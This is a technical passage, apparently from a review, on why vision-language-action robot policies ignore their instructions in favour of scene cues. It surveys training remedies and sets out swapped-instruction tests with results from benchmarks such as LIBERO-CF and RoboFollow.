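where a is the action, s the scene and l the instruction. The left side is large when the instruction makes the action much more likely than the scene alone does. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action. If a scene has two equally common tasks and the action shows which one the person asked for, the probability of the instruction rises from 0.5 to 1, and the ratio is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

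The ratio requires one estimate with the instruction and one without it. LangForce gets both from the same network by changing the order of its inputs, because each token in the language model can use only the tokens before it. The method adds 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, and passes only their final states to the network that generates the movement. It then trains two branches:

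- In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries can use only the image.
- In the full branch, the order is image, instruction, queries. The queries can use both.

Both branches learn to predict the demonstrated movement. The vision-only branch uses a stop-gradient, which passes values forward but blocks the training update that would flow back to the language model. The loss from this branch therefore trains only the movement network and can't push the language model toward the scene shortcut.

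The rest of LangForce's loss is the ratio, which compares how well the model predicts the instruction from the image and the vision-only queries with how well it predicts it from the image alone. A second stop-gradient holds the image-only term fixed. Without it, the model could increase the ratio by getting worse at predicting instructions from images, which would damage its language ability.

The robot runs only the full branch, so it is no slower than before. Training takes slightly longer, but the two branches can share the processing of the images, which make up most of the input.

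On the four object-moving tasks of SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Lian and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| Ordinary policy that also learns to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Queries only | 57.5% |
| Two branches without the ratio | 61.3% |
| Ratio without the movement loss in the vision-only branch | 63.3% |
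| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

The theory doesn't fully explain this gain. Averaged over the data, the ratio is the conditional mutual information between instruction and action. This is zero when every scene has only one task, so the method has nothing to reward in such data.

The implementation also differs from the formula, which uses the action. The queries in the vision-only branch have access only to the image, so they can't add any information about the instruction. Because the second term is held fixed, the update trains the network to predict the instruction from the image through the queries. This is close to the extra loss in the second row of the table, which barely helped. Lian and colleagues warn that such a loss can strengthen the shortcut. The ratio still added five points to the two-branch version, perhaps because it makes the queries represent the objects named in the instructions.

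### Did LangForce make policies follow instructions better?

Lian and colleagues measured ordinary task success and did not run a swapped-instruction test. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that policies can often complete the standard SimplerEnv tasks without the instruction. This seems to conflict with the near-zero success of the policy that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone. Either way, a higher score on these tasks could come from better grasping.

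The LangForce tests closest to a swap use several tasks in the same scene. On LIBERO Goal, success rose only from 97.4% to 99.4%, because the ordinary policy already followed the instructions there. In a real-robot test, the training data included 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce picked and placed the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. The gain is large, but the instruction was already necessary in this training data, so the experiment doesn't show that LangForce can make a policy use a redundant instruction.

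*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared LangForce with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO. When the task changed to a different object in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 21% of episodes on average across the four suites, and π0.5 in 1%. When the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded in 7% and π0.5 in about 21%. Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce made the policy rely too much on language and too little on the image. The two policies also have different backbones and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of LangForce's method.

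The changed-task scores have a further problem. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that the usual LIBERO-PRO software takes the instruction from a file name that doesn't change with the task. A policy may therefore receive the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal, and would then fail even if it followed its instruction perfectly. When π0.5 got the new instruction, it succeeded in 26% of episodes. The gap between 21% and 1% is hard to interpret without knowing which instruction each policy received.

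Park and colleagues tested whether LangForce could follow instructions about how to do a task by rerunning 84 failed episodes with a correction added to the instruction, such as advice to grasp lower. This rescued 6.0% of the episodes, compared with 9.5% for simply trying again and 1.2% for a reversed correction. The difference between the real and reversed corrections could be due to chance. In another independent test, *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that LangForce did not close the gap between familiar tasks and new layouts or instructions.

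### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues' task scrubbing makes the visual cue a less reliable guide to the task. During training, a small classifier predicts the task from the average of the visual tokens just before they enter the language model, and the visual pathway learns to make the classifier fail.

A gradient-reversal layer between the two makes this possible. It leaves the visual features unchanged on the way forward, but flips the sign of the classifier's gradient on the way back. With learning rate η, the updates are

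classifier weights: φ ← φ − ηw ∇L(task)

visual weights: θ ← θ − η[∇L(action) − w ∇L(task)]

L(task) is the classifier's error, L(action) is the usual movement error, and w sets the scrubbing strength. The same training step improves the classifier and changes the visual features to make the task harder to predict from them. If the policy normally keeps its vision encoder frozen, as SmolVLA does, the trainer adds a small trainable adapter after the encoder.

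The table shows the results for the two LIBERO tasks with different camera angles, averaged over three training runs. Each cell gives the result without scrubbing, then with it.

| Policy | Success in crossed tests | Took the shortcut | Success on familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with an earlier backbone | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
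| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

These results are direct evidence that the policy follows the instruction when the visual cue conflicts with it. π0 improved with almost no loss on familiar pairs. For π0.5, two of the three runs worked, but the third still took the shortcut in about 90% of crossed episodes. SmolVLA improved greatly even though it had taken no shortcuts before, so scrubbing must also help in some other way, perhaps by making the policy less sensitive to the camera angle.

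Scrubbing also worked in the test where the background color indicated which way to move a cube, but it lowered success on familiar pairs by more than in the previous test. π0's success rose from 0% to 62% in crossed tests and fell from 94% to 85% on familiar pairs. π0.5 fell from 97% to 57% on familiar pairs and still took the shortcut in 39% of crossed episodes. On the real robot with the blue towel, crossed success rose from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for the version with the earlier backbone. These real-robot results come from one trained policy per condition.

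Scrubbing left task information in the visual features. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but a new linear classifier trained on the finished policy could still identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues explain that the visual pathway keeps changing how it represents the task, so the rest of the policy can't rely on any one representation. The instruction's meaning stays fixed, which makes it the easier cue to learn. In conditioning terms, scrubbing makes the visual cue less salient.

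The method needs a task label for every demonstration and a well-chosen w. Gerigk and colleagues used values from 0.175 to 12 and chose them partly from results on the crossed tests, with one training run per setting. A trainer therefore has to set up such tests before using the method, and the published results may somewhat overstate how well it works. All the experiments had only two tasks. With many tasks, the features that identify the task may include features of the objects the robot has to find, and removing those features could hurt performance.

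### Penalizing attention to the image

A simpler approach is to add a loss term that penalizes the average attention from action tokens to image tokens. Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others, and each token's weights sum to 1, so a policy that attends less to the image has to attend more to the instruction, the robot's state or other action tokens.

In the same LIBERO test, this raised SmolVLA's crossed success from 10% to 67%, nearly as much as scrubbing did. The version with the earlier backbone reached 56% and stopped taking the shortcut. But π0 kept taking the shortcut in most crossed episodes and reached only 3%, while π0.5 took it in 79% of them and stayed at 0%. Their success on familiar pairs also fell, from 70% to 57% for π0 and from 66% to 50% for π0.5.

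Gerigk and colleagues conclude that attention is an incomplete measure of how information flows through a network. One reason is that a token's contribution is its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so an image token with 5% of the attention can contribute as much as text with 95% if its vector is 19 times as long. Image information can also reach the action tokens through text tokens that have already taken it in, and the penalty doesn't affect that route.

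This doesn't explain why SmolVLA responded differently. Attention knockouts revealed a late correction by language in SmolVLA but not in π0, which suggests that SmolVLA already had a working route from the instruction to the movement. If so, shifting attention to the text would help it more. Gerigk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Giving the instruction a head start

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, pretrain a policy on instructions and movements without any images. An instruction for a whole task is too vague for this, since nobody can put a bottle in a basket without seeing either. They therefore cut existing recordings into short movements with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". The process has four steps:

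1. A program marks the moments when the arm is nearly still or the gripper opens or closes.
2. A vision-language model uses these marks and the video to propose segments and write an instruction for each.
3. People check each segment and discard those with wrong boundaries or descriptions.
4. The program removes the images and keeps the instruction, the robot's state and the movement.

The model proposed 56,899 segments from 9,560 recordings, and 33,116 of the segments passed the check. The policy first learned to predict the movements from the instructions and the robot's state, without images, and was then fine-tuned in the ordinary way with images. For comparison, Lin, Du and colleagues pretrained another policy on the same segments with the images included.

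| Pretraining | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% |
| With images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| Without images, then with them | 86.8% | 96.3% | Not tested |
| Both kinds mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

MetaWorld is another simulated benchmark. The difference between the second and third rows is small in simulation but large on the real robot, where the policy had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places or put a drink in one of nine. Only the instruction specified the target, so the real-robot result is good evidence that pretraining without images helps a policy learn to use instructions when it needs them. It doesn't show what happens when the instructions are redundant during fine-tuning.

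The direct tests of instruction following leave the same gap. A policy trained with images moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases when the image matched the instruction, but in only 35% when the image came from a movement in the opposite direction. Chance is 50%, so the image influenced the policy more than the instruction did. The policy pretrained without images moved in the right direction in 99% of cases, but the researchers tested it before fine-tuning and with the images hidden, so no visual cue competed with the instruction.

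In the earlier Rescorla-Wagner example, an instruction with a large enough head start kept its strength through redundant training. LA4VLA may give the instruction such a head start, but only for words that describe movements. The requests for tomato sauce and BBQ sauce call for nearly the same movements but different bottles. A policy can't learn that difference without images, so the head start may not prevent this kind of shortcut.

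Some of the benefit may come from the more detailed instructions rather than from removing the images. Park and colleagues kept the images and added an instruction for each segment of a recording. When a correction and its reverse called for opposite directions, policies trained this way followed the difference in about 84% of episodes, compared with 53% for policies trained on the original instructions. But they were not consistently more successful at the tasks.

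### Giving vision the head start

In APT, Xu and colleagues first trained the action expert on images and movements, without instructions, while keeping the vision-language model frozen. They then added new layers that receive the instruction and trained the whole policy. The resulting policy followed instructions even though it had learned from images first, so whether a policy ignores instructions must depend on more than which input gets a head start.

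They compared versions of the same policy on a simulated task of moving a named object to a named container. The layout and camera angle varied at random, so the policy needed the instruction. The table also shows whether the action loss could change the vision-language model.

| Image-only pretraining | Action loss changes the vision-language model | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
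|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| No | No | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Pretraining on images helped in every column. This doesn't contradict blocking, because in these scenes the image shows how to reach for an object but not which object the person wants. So the policy still makes large errors when instructions are introduced, and it can reduce those errors by learning to use the instructions.

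Xu and colleagues argue that training on images and movements alone creates no incentive for shortcuts because every image comes with its own movement, but this holds only if similar scenes appear with different tasks. If each scene has only one task, as in LIBERO's Object suite, this pretraining could keep the policy from learning to use the instruction, which makes the method risky for such data.

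### Rebalancing gradients

Another idea is to slow learning about whichever input the policy is learning faster. In the earlier example of a linear policy, the scene gained four times as much strength as the instruction at every step, so their strengths ended at 0.8 and 0.2. If the trainer divides the scene's updates by 4, both end at 0.5. Dividing them by 16 leaves the scene at 0.2 and the instruction at 0.8.

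This is harder in a VLA because the robot also uses the visual weights to find the object and guide its hand, so slowing their updates could slow all of its learning. The language model processes both images and words with many of the same weights, so a trainer can't simply divide their updates between the two.

A cruder measure stops the action loss from changing the vision-language model, which preserves the model's existing language ability. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, this made little difference with familiar objects. Without image-only pretraining, it lowered success with new containers from 66% to 40%. Protecting the language model doesn't guarantee that the action expert will use the information the model encodes about the instruction.

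### Hiding inputs at random

Hiding an input during part of the training forces the policy to learn from the others. In the same linear example, the strengths after long training depend on which input is hidden:

| Hidden at random | Scene | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Only the scene | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only the instruction | 1.00 | 0 |
| Each independently in 30% of examples, followed by training with both | 0.45 | 0.55 |

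If training sometimes hides the scene but never the instruction, the policy has to learn to predict the action from the instruction alone, and the scene then adds nothing. Hiding only the instruction has the opposite effect, so doing this for another reason could make the shortcut worse. A real robot needs the image to find things, so hiding the whole image is practical only for movements like those in LA4VLA.

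The table shows average success after different kinds of pretraining. The last row follows the method in *SCAP* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). *SCAP* first freezes the vision-language model and trains the action expert with 30% of the image and instruction tokens set to zero, then trains the whole policy on complete inputs.

| Pretraining | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs | 42.1% | 47.0% |
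| Images without instructions | 50.2% | 47.4% |
| Whole inputs hidden at random | 46.3% | 48.9% |
| 30% of tokens hidden (SCAP) | 56.5% | 58.6% |

On a real robot, SCAP averaged 77% on three tasks that depended on the instruction, compared with 52% after pretraining on complete inputs. Lin, Lyu and colleagues also changed the instructions at test time and found that SCAP made the policy more sensitive to changes in the task and less sensitive to paraphrases.

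Their explanation for the gain is less certain. Their mathematical model assumes that the scene cue and the instruction are equally likely to disappear. In a real image, the object layout spans many tokens, so much of it remains when 30% are hidden. The target's name may take up only one or two tokens and can disappear completely. As in the linear example, this could favor relying on the scene. SCAP's success may therefore depend on something else, such as learning to cope with incomplete inputs.

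Lin, Lyu and colleagues also argue that training on one input at a time can damage a policy's ability to combine them. An instruction to pick up the cup that matches the plate, for example, requires both the words and the image. In their model, a gate lets the two inputs interact while a parameter u is above zero, but u also affects another part of the prediction. When one input is missing, the gate can't reduce the error, and training for the other part pushes u below zero. The gate then closes and no longer receives the gradient that could reopen it, even after both inputs return. This shows that such damage is possible, but they built the model so that u does both jobs. In their experiments, pretraining on images alone did better than pretraining on complete inputs, by eight points on RoboTwin and less than half a point on RoboCasa.

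Hiding inputs is an older idea, which Lin, Lyu and colleagues trace to ModDrop, a method for recognizing gestures. Recent robot policies use it for several purposes:

- *SLA* (2026) describes a policy that trains with the robot's own state sometimes missing, so that it doesn't learn to repeat a recorded movement whenever the arm is in a familiar position.
- *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking* (2026) reports gains on a real two-armed robot from hiding camera views, text and action queries. These are gains in ordinary success, including in cluttered scenes.
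- *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) describes hiding whichever input the policy depends on most. The dropout starts at zero, rises during training and returns to zero by the end.

The targeted method is meant to prepare robots for camera failures, but it could also suit a policy that relies too much on the scene. However, it uses attention to measure how much the policy depends on an input, and the failed attention penalty in the π models shows that attention can be a misleading measure.

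### Choosing a method

The table compares what each method requires and how much it changed ordinary task success. The changes are in percentage points and come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Requirements | Extra training | Change in ordinary success | Test with changed or conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Query tokens and a second branch; no task labels | Slightly more time per step | +11 on SimplerEnv, +5 on RoboCasa | Mixed results in independent tests |
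| Task scrubbing | Task labels, trainable vision or an adapter, crossed tests for tuning | Little per run, but several runs to choose w | From +32 to −45, depending on the policy and cue | Large gains, with two tasks at a time |
| Attention penalty | Access to the attention weights; no task labels | One more loss term | +5 for SmolVLA, −13 for π0, −16 for π0.5 | Worked for SmolVLA, failed for the π models |
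| LA4VLA | Segments written by a model and checked by people | A pretraining stage | +13 on MetaWorld and +2 on LIBERO over no pretraining | None after fine-tuning |
| APT | New layers for the instruction; scenes shared by several tasks | A pretraining stage | +10 with familiar objects | Gains when the target changed, with the LIBERO-PRO caveat |
| SCAP | A large pretraining dataset (1.2 million recordings in the experiments); no task labels | 100,000 steps before ordinary training | +14 on RoboTwin, +12 on RoboCasa | More sensitive to changes in the task |

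Task scrubbing has the strongest direct evidence, and it suits a team that knows which visual cue competes with the instruction and can set up a few crossed tests. LangForce and SCAP are easier to apply to a large dataset without task labels. A higher success rate on ordinary tests doesn't show that the policy now follows redundant instructions, so the team should also test the policy with swapped instructions before and after applying either method.

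## Testing whether a changed instruction changes the behavior

If the instructions only ask for each scene's usual task, a policy that always repeats that task gets the same score as one that follows its instructions. Fang and colleagues measured how much LIBERO scores depend on the instruction by giving three trained policies empty text instead. Average success fell from 97% to 69% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 97% to 52% for π0.5 and from 94% to 19% for π0. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98% with or without an instruction.

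π0's large drop does not mean that it followed its instructions. When Fang and colleagues asked it for a different object in the Object scenes, it never completed the new task, and it completed the scene's usual task in 45% of episodes. The instruction affected how reliably π0 worked, but not which object it delivered. Finding out whether the instruction selects the task takes a swapped-instruction test.

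### How to run a swapped-instruction test

1. Choose a scene that came with one task in training. This is the habitual task, A.
2. Choose another task, B, that is possible in the same scene. Its object should be visible and within reach, and the policy should have learned the required movement.
3. Check that the policy can do B in a scene where B is the usual task. If it can't, a failure in the test says little about the instruction.
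4. Fix everything except the instruction, including the positions of the objects, the robot's starting pose, the cameras and the time limit. If the policy generates movements from random noise, use the same noise for both instructions.
5. Run the policy from the same set of starting states, once with the instruction for A and once with the instruction for B.
6. Record which object the gripper goes for first. Separately, record whether the policy completes A, B or neither.
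7. Repeat the test with other pairs of tasks and in other scenes.

The Object suite is convenient for this test because every instruction has the form "pick up the [object] and place it in the basket". Each of its ten scenes contains six objects that also appear in the training data. Jiang and colleagues changed only the name of the object, which gave them five alternative tasks per scene with the same kind of movement and destination.

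Studies differ in how they decide which object the robot went for. Fang and colleagues count any contact between the gripper and an object, so a single episode can count for both A and B. In their Object scenes, OpenVLA-OFT touched the usual object in 99.6% of episodes and the requested one in 2.0%, a total above 100%. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the object nearest the gripper when it first closes. This method assigns one object to each episode and is easy to automate in a simulator.

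The episode should continue for a while after the policy completes the requested task. Fang and colleagues trained a real robot to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for only the apple, it often added the banana. A test that stopped as soon as the apple was on the tray would have counted these episodes as correct.

### The instruction effect

The instruction effect is how much more often a policy does task B when told B than when told A, in the same scene:

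instruction effect = P(does B | told B) − P(does B | told A)

In an invented example, a robot's usual task in a scene is to fetch the tomato sauce, and a tester runs 100 episodes with each instruction.

| Outcome | Told to fetch tomato sauce (A) | Told to fetch BBQ sauce (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches tomato sauce | 92 | 55 |
| Fetches BBQ sauce | 2 | 30 |
| Fetches neither | 6 | 15 |

The instruction effect is 30% − 2% = 28 percentage points. An ordinary test would have used only the first instruction and given a success rate of 92%.

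The new instruction also reduced how often the robot fetched the tomato sauce by 37 points. That drop overstates how well the robot follows instructions, because 9 of the 37 points come from an increase in episodes where it fetched neither bottle. In those episodes, the new instruction disrupted the habitual task but didn't get the robot to do the requested one.

Subtracting P(does B | told A) matters when the policy does B even if told to do A. If the robot fetched the BBQ sauce in 90% of episodes with either instruction, its success rate when told to fetch the sauce would be 90%, but the instruction effect would be zero.

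Limited skill also lowers the instruction effect. If the robot drops the BBQ sauce in 40% of attempts, the effect can't exceed 60 points, even if the robot always reaches for the right bottle. The tester can therefore calculate the effect twice, once for completed tasks and once for the first object the robot goes for.

### What other changes to the instruction can show

Many papers test a policy's use of language by deleting, corrupting or rewording the instruction, which is easier than finding a second task whose instruction can be swapped in. The table compares these tests with a swap.

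| Instruction | What the test can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | Whether the policy can do the usual task from its other inputs | Whether a different request would change the task |
| Gibberish or an unrelated sentence | Whether the words affect the policy at all | Whether they move it toward the requested task |
| Paraphrase | Whether the policy copes with new wording | Whether it uses the wording, since a policy that ignores text also passes |
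| Request for an absent object | Whether the policy starts a familiar movement without the object | Whether the scene or the instruction triggered the movement |
| Another feasible task | Whether the instruction changes which task the policy does | Whether the policy locates the named object or goes to a place it learned in training |

Results with unrelated sentences are especially easy to misread, because a policy can react to unfamiliar text without following a changed instruction. Jiang and colleagues gave GR00T sentences generated from templates, such as a request to find a rusty umbrella and bring it to a volcano, and its success at the usual tasks in the Object suite fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. But when they asked for another object in the scene, GR00T completed that task in only 0.5% of trials.

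*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. The policy made nearly the same movement when the instruction was gibberish ("fdsgfdsgsd"). This is good evidence that the policy could do this task without a meaningful instruction, but it doesn't show what the policy would do if asked for the milk instead.

Results with paraphrases are also ambiguous. *LIBERO-PRO* reports in its introduction that policies are severely sensitive to rewording, but its results section describes them as apparently stable and attributes this to overfitting. A policy could be stable because it understands both wordings or because it uses neither, and a paraphrase test can't distinguish these explanations.

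Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing from the scene. The arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When alphabet soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup. The policy evidently did not check that the right object was there. But the instruction still named the salad dressing, so either the instruction or the familiar scene could have made the arm go there.

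### Default tasks and motor failures

A policy may complete the requested task only because it tends to do that task anyway. A small real-robot test by Guo and colleagues may include such a case. After fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with eight instructions from its training data and in 6 of 40 with eight new ones. Four of the six successes were on a request for the blue cube and two were on a request for the larger blue object, which was probably the same cube. The robot failed every trial with the other six new instructions. When asked for the red cube, it went for the blue one in at least one trial. It is unclear whether any of the six successes depended on understanding the request without a count of how often the robot picks up the blue cube regardless of the instruction.

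A failed grasp is not necessarily a failure to follow the instruction. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each real scene and a single demonstration of each alternative. In the two scenes in the table, the task with 20 demonstrations was picking up a can of Coke in one and the middle of three identical cups in the other. They ran ten trials with each instruction.

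| Requested object | Went for the requested object | Picked it up | Went for the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprite | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Fanta | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Left cup | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Right cup | 3 | 3 | 7 |

With the Sprite, the robot always went for the correct can, so all four failures were problems with the grasp. With the left cup, the robot usually chose the wrong object and picked it up without difficulty. More grasping practice could help with the Sprite, but it wouldn't make the robot choose the left cup.

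### Swapped instructions in familiar scenes

LIBERO-CF has 50 tasks with swapped instructions. Fifteen target background objects in the Spatial scenes, 10 target a different item in the Object scenes, 10 are longer tasks, and 15 involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Fang and colleagues ran each policy 50 times on each task, for 2,500 trials per policy.

Jiang and colleagues tested only the Object scenes and six real scenes, using tasks that needed the same movement as the usual task. They also tested two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future camera images as well as movements. The table gives the results of both studies. In the LIBERO-CF rows, "went for" means the gripper touched the object. In the other rows, it means a clear approach or an attempt to handle the object.

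| Test | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for usual object | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| LIBERO-CF | π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| LIBERO-CF | π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| LIBERO-CF | X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |
| Object scenes | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
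| Object scenes | GR00T | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Object scenes | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Object scenes | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real scenes | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real scenes | GR00T | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In every row, the policy did the unrequested task much more often than the requested one. This rules out general clumsiness as the main explanation. It also shows that learning to predict future images was not enough to make the two world-action models follow instructions.

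LIBERO-CF's averages combine tasks of very different difficulty. π0.5 completed 24.4% of the requested tasks with background objects but only 6.9% of those with unfamiliar objects, and it may have failed some of the latter because it could not recognize the object. The Object scenes that Jiang and colleagues used are a cleaner test of instruction following because the policies had trained on all the objects.

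The LIBERO-CF results for π0.5 appear reproducible. Zhang and colleagues reran three of the four LIBERO-CF suites and got success rates of 24.7%, 5.6% and 6.5%, compared with 24.4%, 5.8% and 6.9% in the original study.

The instruction effect can also be estimated for the Object scenes. With the original instructions, π0.5 completed the usual task in 98.2% of trials, so it could have completed the new task in at most about 1.8%. When asked to do the new task, it succeeded in 11.5% of trials, so the instruction effect was between about 10 and 12 points. For GR00T, the same calculation gives −1 to 0.5 points, which is effectively zero.

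LIBERO-PRO changes LIBERO's tasks in five ways: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task. All three had scored above 90% on ordinary LIBERO, but they almost always failed when the positions or tasks changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of episodes on the Goal suite when the objects' positions changed.

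Only the changed tasks test whether a policy follows a new instruction. Near-zero scores on them are weak evidence that it doesn't, because of the software problem that *RageVLA* pointed out. Zhang and colleagues later ran the changed tasks in the Object, Goal and Spatial suites. π0.5 went for the requested object first in 45% of episodes and completed 30% of the tasks. OpenVLA-OFT went for the requested object first in 22% of episodes and completed 10% of the tasks.

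Two more benchmarks from 2026 test the same ability. According to Jiang and colleagues, *LangGap* swaps instructions within existing scenes, and *InstructMove* adds distractors so that only the instruction determines which of several possible actions is right.

### RoboFollow

LIBERO-CF gives policies new instructions in scenes that had only one task in training. The RoboFollow benchmark makes the instruction necessary during training as well as testing. It has 75 tasks but only six starting scenes, with up to 16 tasks per scene. Guo and colleagues calculate that knowing the scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with an average of 0.88 bits for the four LIBERO suites.

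They then test each policy at four levels:

- L0 uses familiar instructions in familiar layouts.
- L1 keeps the instruction but swaps objects. If the policy has learned to pick up the block to the right of the red ball, for example, the red and green balls trade places.
- L2 keeps the layout but combines known words in a new way, such as "the block to the left of the red cylinder".
- L3 changes both the layout and the instruction.

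Every target movement occurs in the training data, so the policies don't have to produce new ones. Guo and colleagues score intent (whether the policy chose the right object, route or condition) separately from whether it carried out the movement. The table gives intent scores averaged over the four task groups.

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92% | 56% | 39% | 36% |
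| π0.5 with empty instructions | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| π0 | 94% | 43% | 27% | 30% |

The difference between the first two rows at L0 shows that π0.5 used its instructions when the training data required them. But it had not learned to follow them in new layouts or when they combined familiar words in new ways. A swapped-instruction test that used only L0 tasks would have missed this problem, because π0.5 would have switched correctly between the tasks it was trained on.

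The table shows the intent scores for several remedies that Guo and colleagues tried on one group of 16 tasks. The middle two policies use Qwen3-VL, a stronger vision-language model than the one in π0.5.

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94% | 76% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL with GR00T's action network | 68% | 6% | 31% | 15% |
| The same, also trained on questions about the scene | 68% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
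| LangForce | 65% | 6% | 19% | 0% |
| π0.5 with classifier-free guidance | 56% | 50% | 31% | 31% |

None of the remedies closed the gap between familiar and changed tasks. The stronger vision-language model had answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while the fine-tuned π0.5 had answered only 3, yet the policy built on the stronger model did worse at every level. Classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the instruction's effect on the predicted movement, also lowered the scores at every level.

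Doubling the number of demonstrations per task raised π0.5's intent score only slightly, from 88% to 94% at L0 and from 34% to 38% at L2, so the gap between the two levels stayed about the same. Training on five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the score at L3 from 42% to 53% but made almost no difference at L2.

Guo and colleagues did not train any policy on more varied layouts. This omission matters because a policy that has only seen the red ball in one place can learn that place instead of what the words mean. Their results are therefore good evidence that these remedies are insufficient, but weak evidence that current policies can't learn to follow instructions from better data.

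### Instruction shortcuts

RoboFollow's spatial-relation tasks show that a policy can depend on the instruction and still go to the wrong object. In one familiar layout, π0 chose correctly among 16 tasks 98% of the time, which it could not have done without the instruction. When objects traded places, its intent score fell to 0%.

Zhang and colleagues call it an instruction shortcut when a policy responds to an instruction by moving the arm to where the named object was in training, even if the object is now somewhere else. They tested for it by asking for a different object in five scenes from the Object suite. They chose combinations of scene and object in which the requested object's current position, its position in training, and the position of the scene's usual target were all different. The table shows how often the gripper first closed at each position.

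| Policy | Episodes | Usual target's place | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

All six policies almost never reached for the requested object, so their instruction effects were close to zero, but they failed in different ways. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always took the scene shortcut, while the new instruction nearly always changed where π0 went. A test that recorded only whether a policy did the requested task, the habitual task or neither would count most of π0's episodes as "neither", which could look like random failure.

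The table also makes the results of Jiang and colleagues harder to interpret. They found that π0.5 usually went for the scene's original target. In the Object suite, every task has its target in one of only two places. If the requested object and the scene's original target were in the same place during training, either shortcut would send the arm to the original target. So some episodes that look like scene shortcuts may have been instruction shortcuts. It is hard to know how many, because the two studies used different combinations of scene and request.

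To confirm that the policies were going to places rather than objects, Zhang and colleagues kept the original instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. The five policies other than π0.5 closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 reached the object in 42 of 200 episodes, but in 14 of those the object had moved to where other tasks had their targets, so the policy may have been repeating a learned movement to that position.

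The distance an object moves also affects the result. In the Goal suite, Zhang and colleagues moved objects to new places and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached every object moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved farther. π0 reached 43% in the first group and none in the other two. A small displacement is therefore a weak test, because a policy may start toward the old place and correct its course once the gripper is close to the object.

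To detect both shortcuts, a tester should choose scenes in which the three places are well separated and record where the gripper first closes. If a policy passes, the tester can move the requested object more than 30 cm, to a place that no training task used, and run the test again.

### How many trials a test needs

To show at 95% confidence that its policy follows swapped instructions more than 95% of the time, a team needs 59 successes in a row. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the probability of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. The table gives the number of trials for other claims.

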